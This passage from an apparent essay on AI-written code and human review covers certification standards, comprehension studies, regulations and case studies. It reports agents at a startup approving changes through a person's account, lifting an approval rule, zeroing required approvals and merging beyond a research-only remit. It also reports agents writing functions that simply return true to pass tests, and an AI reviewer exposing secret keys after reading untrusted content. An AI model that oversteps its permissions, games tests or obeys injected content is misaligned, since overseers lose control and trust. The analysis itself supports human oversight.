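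How much has to be proved about a tool therefore depends on the team's process. A coding agent might count as TCL1 while reviewers read all the code and thorough tests follow. If the team stops reading the code, the same agent's rating depends on how well the tests and analysers would detect its mistakes, and it could rise to TCL3. So the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove the review, as it is in aviation when a team drops a further activity.

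For railways, the current European standard is EN 50716, published in November 2023. It replaces several standards, including EN 50128, the older standard for railway software, according to BSI's *BS EN 50716:2023* (2023). EN 50716 isn't retrospective, but upgrades and maintenance that began after its publication should follow it, according to QA Systems' *From EN 50128 to EN 50716*. Like IEC 61508, EN 50716 sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the running program. T2 tools help with testing or verification and could miss a fault. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program. Teams must justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools for software at any of the four safety integrity levels.

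| Kind of tool | Aviation | Cars | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only miss an error | TQL-5 | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on detection | T2 |
| Can only miss an error, but the team drops another check because of it | TQL-4 for Levels A and B, otherwise TQL-5 | Probably higher, since less remains to detect an error | T2 |
| Writes code | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on detection | T3 |

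An AI reviewer would fall in one of the first two rows and a coding agent in the third. A tool's railway class doesn't change when a team drops another check, so the justification would have to address the dropped check.

### New guidance on AI

DO-178C already applies to AI-written code in one sense, because its objectives concern the code, whatever produced it. The committee had instructions to keep those objectives independent of any particular technology. Newer guidance deals mostly with other uses of AI.

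The railway standard mentions AI in a table of techniques for designing the architecture of safety functions, and some readers have evidently taken this to cover AI in development tools too. A draft amendment, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), would clarify that the table doesn't strictly apply to support tools and explain how the standard's provisions on AI apply to them. It would not change the technical requirements, partly because mature standards for verifying AI in such systems don't yet exist. If the committee adopts the amendment, a coding agent would presumably count as a T3 tool that the team has to justify.

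EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they set general standards for the assurance, human factors and ethics of AI systems that assist people or work with them, such as an assistant that helps a crew compare its options. They therefore concern what AI does in aviation more than how programmers use it to write conventional software. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

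## What does review provide besides finding faults?

Qualified tools, tests and AI reviewers can all take over some of the work of finding faults. Human review also ensures that a second person has seen the code and can stop a change the author wants. Both benefits exist even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

### Who knows the code afterwards?

In *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby and Bird (2013) measured how far review spreads knowledge by comparing the number of files each developer had changed with the number they had changed or reviewed. Including reviewed files raised the count by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. At those rates, a developer who had changed 20 files would have changed or reviewed about 33 to 50.

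Counting a file as known to everyone who has reviewed it is generous, because a reviewer may have looked at only a few lines. Still, the team has someone else to ask when the author is ill or leaves. Google's developers also listed education among the goals of review.

It is less clear that review makes authors better programmers. *Knowledge Transfer in Modern Code Review* (Caulo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) followed 728 developers through 32,062 reviewed pull requests on GitHub. If developers learn from review, their later pull requests should be accepted more often, take less time to review, and draw fewer and friendlier comments. The researchers found no such effect, but say their study design may be the reason. Developers who improve may also take on harder changes, which would hide the improvement. The study measured only what authors learn, so it doesn't contradict Rigby and Bird, who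 counted what reviewers see.

### How well do people understand code that an AI wrote for them?

When people write their own code, at least one person has worked through it before review begins, but that may not be true when an AI system writes it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this on 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five small faults in each of the two written methods and in a ready-made version of the third, and gave the participant an unannounced test of finding them.

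| | Own code | Code made with the AI chat | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People who had directed the AI understood the result less well than their own code, but much better than a stranger's. A reviewer starts out like the participants reading a stranger's code (third column), so the person who prompted the AI begins with a better understanding than any colleague. The AI also saved about ten minutes of programming per task, while searching for faults took only half a minute longer, which looks like a good trade for methods this small. However, participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less, and ten admitted checking the AI's code only superficially.

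Coding agents leave people less to do than a chatbot does, and people seem to understand the resulting code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

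The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did little better than the others, even though they started from better code. Balepur and colleagues found that both good starting code and understanding helped with this task, and the agent's users had better code but less understanding.

Reviewing the agent's edits seemed to help. The seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. But the file-by-file group still scored below the average for chatbot users, and it had started with more knowledge of web programming. These groups are tiny, and both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A newer agent would probably write better code, but that wouldn't by itself make its user understand more.

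### Can explanations on demand teach the same things?

Monperrus expects agents' explanations to spread knowledge instead. They are available at any hour, and nobody has to wait for a senior colleague.

The best support comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 developers used a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so this result goes against its commercial interest.

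Asking an AI assistant for explanations can preserve learning. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users in their study into six groups by how they used the assistant. Three groups asked for explanations or posed conceptual questions, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The other three, which included people who handed over the whole task, averaged 24% to 39%.

But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who ask good questions may learn more anyway. Other evidence is less favourable. In the experiment with the web game, which compared four ways of prompting the agent, the six students who asked it to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension, perhaps because the most confused students were the ones who asked. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 10 of 15 participants said that GitHub Copilot had not helped them understand an existing codebase, and those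 who sought explanations found them insufficient.

An explanation also helps only if somebody reads it. A developer under pressure can skip it and still merge the change, whereas review makes understanding the change part of a colleague's job. The survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that engineers now ask AI instead of reading documentation, and learn fewer programming languages or learn them more superficially.

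Some knowledge isn't in the code, so an agent can't explain it. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, 12 of 13 reports described how questions about syntax, libraries and implementation were disappearing because AI answers them. The juniors still asked senior colleagues about business rules, project conventions and architecture. An agent could teach a newcomer at the shop how `refund` works, but not the unwritten 30-day deadline.

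Human review is also losing some of its teaching role. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 195 people explained how their communication changes on AI-authored pull requests, and 54 of them described moving from mentoring to blunter or more checklist-like comments. Some said there was no author to teach. A team that keeps review only for its educational value should check that developers still learn from it, for example by asking them a few questions about code they recently approved.

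### Why a second person has to agree

Separation of duties means that no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. A bank may require two employees to release a large payment, so that a thief has to corrupt or deceive both. Code review does the same for software when authors can't approve their own changes. It protects against a dishonest programmer and against an outsider who has taken over an honest programmer's account.

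Suppose someone with access to the shop's code adds these lines to the refund function, with a variable `limit` in place of the order's total:

```python
limit = order.total
if current_customer.id == 48213:
    limit = order.total * 10
```

A programmer could add a line of code that gives a larger refund to customer 48213, the programmer's cousin. The types are correct, no customer's text reaches a database command, and no test uses that customer number, so automated checks may not catch it. A coverage rule might report that the line never ran, but the programmer could add a test that expects the larger refund.

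Someone could write a gate that rejects hard-coded customer numbers, but a malicious author would then use another condition, such as an order placed at a particular minute. A gate rejects only the patterns somebody specified in advance. A colleague who reads the diff can ask why customer 48213 is special without having anticipated that condition.

Reviewers can miss malicious changes, especially if the author disguises them. But even a poor reviewer makes an attack riskier, because the author can't know which changes will get a careful look. That deterrent disappears if the author controls the approval.

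### Twelve weeks at a fintech startup

Manji studied what happens to this control when agents work through people's accounts. His company, Bashi AI, builds software for credit funds and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data. To show that it controlled changes, the company required each change to pass an automatic check and be approved from an account other than the author's.

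From 3 October 2026, the rule held for all 263 changes that people or agents merged into the main code. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approvals were submitted by an agent through Manji's own GitHub account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub recorded an author and a different approver, as it would have for two people.

In some of these 71 cases the agent passed on Manji's decision, and in others he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which, so nobody can tell now. Most of the agents' approval commands ran a script that approved a change once all its automatic checks had passed. An agent had reviewed the code beforehand, but if Manji didn't look at it himself, the "second person" was another run of the automated system.

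The agents also had the power to change the rule itself, since they used an administrator's account:

- On 25 September, one agent extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another agent lifted it, and nine changes went in before the agents restored it.
- On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later.
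- In August, an agent with instructions only to research and report merged two pull requests.

The team wrote down 45 corrections for its agents. Technical mechanisms enforced 3 of them and partly enforced another 7. The rest were written instructions that a later agent might not follow.

The remaining 192 changes had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from their computers. One engineer said AI reviewers read the code and drafted the comments, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided. That engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a problem, but GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

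The evidence comes from one startup, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers he surveyed. But the main finding is based on GitHub's records and the agents' saved transcripts rather than anyone's memory, and it makes his own company look worse.

He suggests giving each agent its own identity, accepting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the rules. This works as long as no agent can use a listed person's account. Bashi AI had not yet made these changes three days after the study ended.

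### Do the rules require a person to read the code?

Outside safety-critical fields, where certification standards apply, the main security rules mostly require someone to control and approve changes. They differ on whether a tool can do the review.

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires companies to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release. Version 4 lets companies automate this review, but if they do it manually, it sets conditions such as having a reviewer other than the author. Even when the review is automated, changes to live systems still need documented approval by authorised parties under a separate requirement.

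In its Secure Software Development Framework, NIST, the American standards institute, leaves each organisation to decide whether to use code review, analysis by tools, or both. NIST defines code review as a person looking directly at the code.

SLSA is a framework for protecting software from tampering on its way to users. According to Manji, its draft requirements for source code call for two trusted people to agree to changes on protected branches. An AI reviewer's approval would not count as one of the two. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve its changes, but two people don't have to review them.

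The Linux kernel has specific rules for contributions made with AI. Everyone who submits a change adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. AI agents may not add this line, because only a person can legally certify this. The submitter must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

| Rule | Is an automatic review enough? | What people must still do |
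|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Yes, for the code review | Approve changes to live systems |
| NIST's framework | Yes, if the organisation chooses it | Decide how to check the code |
| SOC 2 | Not specified | Answer for how the company authorises and approves changes |
| SLSA's draft for source code | No | Two trusted persons agree |
| Linux kernel | No | Review the AI's code, sign off and take responsibility |

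Many open-source projects are moving toward the kernel's approach. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, which found that 118 had policies on AI. Of those, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

### Who is liable if nobody read the code?

StrongDM, a security company, bars humans from reviewing code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that if the company's software fails because of an error no person saw, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller is liable. The post adds that sellers still use the same contract terms as when people wrote and read every line, and that these terms disclaim nearly all liability.

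The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, damages their property or destroys data they don't use professionally, the manufacturer has to compensate them even if it wasn't careless. Contract terms can't remove this liability. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

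Under this directive, the test is whether a product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a colleague read the code or that an agent wrote it. Review still helps indirectly, by preventing defects. Records may matter too, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't.

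However, the directive doesn't cover most of the concerns in the Stanford post. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company that loses money because StrongDM's software let an intruder in would have to rely on its contract. The directive also wouldn't help the shop recover the €1,980 it overpays when the refund function confuses cents with euros.

### Answering for a change without reading every line

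None of these rules lets an agent be held responsible. A person or company has to answer for releasing software, because only they can pay compensation, lose a job or explain themselves to a customer. Reading every line is a separate task, and outside projects like the kernel, a person may be able to delegate much of it.

Some approvals add nothing. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled an approval whenever the code changed afterwards, and 29 of 106 cancellations happened only because someone had updated the branch with the latest main code. One engineer called the effort of re-approving an unchanged diff "close to zero". A program can check whether a diff has changed, so nobody needs to re-approve one that hasn't.

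Signing off on a change also has little value if the person who signs doesn't understand it. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted the person who submits an AI-authored change to be able to explain it and maintain it later. The experiments on comprehension suggest that people who prompt an agent and accept its edits often don't learn enough to do this. Whoever approves the change needs enough knowledge to judge whether to reject it, and enough time to do so.

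How much someone needs to know to answer for a change depends on the change. For the refund function, someone at the shop should know who can trigger a payment, what limits its size and how to switch the feature off. They could learn this from a short specification and a few trial refunds, without reading `money_text`, as long as they trust the checks that connect the specification and trials to the code.

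## What has happened where people stopped reading the code?

Anyone responsible for a change they haven't read depends on whatever replaces reading it. A few developers have chosen to work this way and published accounts of it. In many other projects, people now read a smaller share of the code, though nobody seems to have decided that they should.

### StrongDM's simulated users

In July 2025 McCarthy and two colleagues at StrongDM started a team that would write no code by hand. Their agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then took shortcuts, such as writing functions that just returned `true`. The team now relies on scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. A language model judges runs through these scenarios, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

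This measure suits software that behaves a little differently each time, but an average can hide a rare, serious fault. If 2,970 of 3,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 99% whether the other 30 produced clumsy messages or one of them let a former employee into the payroll files. That matters here because the team's software helps manage users' permissions across connected services, according to Willison, who visited the team in October 2025 (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026).

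Real services limit how many requests a tester can send, so StrongDM's agents built working copies of six of them, including Slack and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies. As Willison understood it, the agents worked from the services' public documentation. An agent that misreads the documentation could build the same mistake into the product and the copy, as with the stand-in payment service that wrongly accepts cents. The team partly guards against this by requiring each copy to work with popular client libraries for the real service. Such a library would probably expose a wrong field name, but it might pass on an amount in the wrong unit without raising an error.

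McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison calculates this as $20,000 a month per engineer and says that cost would make the approach far less interesting to him. McCarthy's account includes no figures for faults found once the software was in use, and it wasn't possible to get them from a visit three months after the team started.

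### A million lines of Rust

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers release memory by hand, and many of its bugs were memory errors that Rust's compiler would reject. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines to Rust. Claude agents did it in 11 days in May 2026.

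The change added more than a million lines. Fagan's inspection teams read about 150 lines an hour. At that pace, a team would need about 6,700 hours to read the added lines, or over three years of full-time meetings.

The main test of correctness was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had tested the Zig one. Two further Claude sessions reviewed each change. They saw the code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, Rust's compiler had accepted code that passed a block of memory to an outside library and released it immediately, though the library still needed it. The library would have used the freed memory and then released it a second time.

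Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the rules for handling memory himself, and tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he checked the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, agents kept undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands.

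Sumner has an interest in the port looking successful. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

### A parser checked against thousands of commands

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that splits command-line instructions into their parts, and says he rarely reviews its code. His AI assistant, Netclaw, uses the program to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. A mistake in ShellSyntaxTree could let Netclaw run a command that nobody approved.

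The oracle is a collection of thousands of commands, each with the analysis that the parser should produce. Stannard took the commands for bash, the usual Linux command language, from Netclaw's logs. He then made up commands for PowerShell, Microsoft's equivalent, based on the same kinds of task, so the PowerShell set may miss oddities that bash doesn't share. Checking the parser against the whole collection takes under a minute, and an agent once worked alone on the parser for about two and a half days. Stannard spends his time on specifications and on finding new examples.

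He also limited what the parser does. It doesn't determine whether a command is safe, and it reports when a command is too complicated for it to analyse.

Stannard does see regressions, and he adds the failures to the collection. This probably works better when the parser fails to recognise an approved command, because the user gets an unnecessary question and notices. When the parser wrongly matches an unapproved command, the assistant runs it without asking, and someone has to go looking to find the mistake. Stannard says he measures both kinds of error, but he gives no counts.

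He doesn't recommend the approach for most software. Applications with user data, passwords and links to other systems take a lot of effort to verify, and he thinks developers should read most of the code that language models write for them.

### Which check was missing?

Faults have reached merged code or users despite automatic checks, and in several cases it is fairly clear which additional check would have helped.

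The project had memory errors that led Sumner to Rust, even though it ran its tests with a memory checker on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock. The test suite that missed those errors was also the main check on whether the port was correct. Rust's compiler now catches only some of the errors the tests miss, because the port closely imitates the Zig code and still contains unsafe code that the team plans to reduce.

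An AI reviewer can also introduce a security vulnerability. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites a demonstration that Anthropic's Claude Code reviewer for GitHub could expose the secret keys on a project's server after it encountered untrusted content.

| Fault | What it got past | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in the Zig version of Bun | Tests, a memory checker, fuzzing | A compiler that tracks who may release memory |
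| An agent's search routine that lost keys inserted in descending order | The project's tests and a merge | Comparing old and new routines on keys in random order |
| Commands that Stannard's parser misread | Thousands of example commands | Similar commands in the collection |
| Secret keys exposed by an AI reviewer | The reviewer was itself the check | Keeping the keys where the reviewer can't reach them |

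The search routine, one of the 30 merged speed-ups that Qi and colleagues re-ran, is the clearest case of agent-written code that passed its checks with a fault in it. They found the fault by testing and did not report harm to users. The Zig errors may not have been in agent-written code.

### How reading declined without a decision

At one company that told its developers to double their output with AI, automated review overtook human review. In July 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reported that the company took ten months to reach its target, and that by then about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The added pull requests were also larger, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

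When output grows this fast, people can review more changes than before and still leave many more unread. For example, if a team's pull requests double from 100 to 200 while the share that a person reviews falls from 90% to 70%, the number reviewed rises from 90 to 140 and the number not reviewed rises from 10 to 60.

In public projects, the only reviewers of an agent's code are often other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had comments only from AI reviewers, 10% only from people and 31% from both. So people visibly took part in about 16% of all pull requests.

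That doesn't show that maintainers neglect agents' work in particular. Where Duma and colleagues could compare the two within the same projects, people took part in 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of those by humans. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. The researchers counted a silent approval as no review, so the share of pull requests that somebody read is higher than these figures.

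*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that pull requests made with AI received human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of the gap that other researchers find. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once.

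Maintainers also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some changes unreviewed did so for 25% of agents' bug fixes, 41% of their refactorings and 69% of their changes to tests. For people's pull requests, the rate stayed between 8% and 14% whatever the type. The researchers suggest that projects skip what looks least risky. But an agent can weaken the tests that its next change has to pass, even though changes to tests look harmless because they don't alter the product. The researchers also found that review of agents' pull requests had been improving over time.

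### What became of the merged code

Xia and Miller tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Both kinds of line were later changed at about the same rate. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines 49% more often than people's, and within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code, so a team that skips reading code before a merge may have to do some of that reading later, when it fixes bugs.

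Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found larger differences between agents than between agents and people. Kraishan counted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests as reverted, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. A pull request counted as reverted if the message of a later commit to its most-changed file mentioned a revert, but in a busy file that commit might have undone somebody else's change.

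The two studies also got different results on security. Kraishan found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller found 14% more warnings, and 51% more serious warnings, per line of agents' code than of people's. They used different tools from Kraishan, counted by line instead of by pull request, and studied mostly newer code. Both studies relied on pattern-matching tools, which miss many real vulnerabilities and raise many false alarms, so neither result shows which code is safer.

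Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far such choices decide the result. They ran 88 versions of one analysis on 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 projects. An invented example shows why the unit of counting matters:

| An agent's merged changes | Lines added | Lines changed later | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
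| Small change | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Counting each line once | 1,100 | 110 | 10% |
| Counting each pull request once | | | 32.5% |

If 20% of human lines had changed, the agent's code would look more durable when counted by line and less durable when counted by pull request. In the real data, a single pull request held 41.7% of all the lines Devin had written, and developers changed few of those lines. Devin's code changed about 10% less often than people's when counted by line, but 19% more often when counted by pull request. Neither difference was reliable once the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

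The choice of method mattered less for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise more closely. Their code lasted at least as long as human-written code in 43 of 44 versions of the analysis, mostly because of Copilot. Code can last without being correct, since developers may leave it alone because nobody uses it or wants to touch it.

The higher rate of corrections is less certain. In a re-run of Xia and Miller's design on the new data, agents' code needed corrections 32% less often than people's when corrections were identified by keywords, and 37% more often when they were identified by language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's sorting had agreed closely with human labels on 100 commits, much more closely than the later study's keyword rules did, so the re-run weakens their finding without overturning it.

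### Does less reading cause more faults?

None of these studies isolates the effect of reading the code, though Xia and Miller come closest. They found that projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review later changed agents' code more often, relative to people's code. In their model, this relative rate was 1.75 times as high in projects that reviewed no pull requests as in projects that reviewed all of them. That works out to about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points merged without review, with an uncertainty range from almost no increase to about 12%. The rate covers every later change, including new features, and the model's six project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. A hurried team might also skip reviews and give its agents vague tasks, so the vague tasks could account for some of the later changes.

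Kraishan's figures point the other way, if anything. Review records exist for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's, yet developers reverted Codex's about half as often as Copilot's. Codex may have had easier tasks, which needed less review and led to fewer reverts.

At the company with the output target, the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat as review moved from people to automatic tools. That is encouraging, but the number of pull requests doubled, so a flat rate means about twice as many reverts. Reverts also happen only after someone notices a problem. The models and AI reviewers were changing during those months too, and improvements in them could have hidden any harm from people reading less code.

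A company could settle the question for its own code by choosing at random which agent-written changes to merge unread once they pass the gates. Suppose 4% of the changes that people read later need a revert or an urgent fix, and 5% of the unread ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

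changes in each group. The company in the July study handled about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, so it could collect enough in roughly two months and then wait for faults to appear. It could leave out code that handles payments or permissions, but then the result wouldn't apply to that code.
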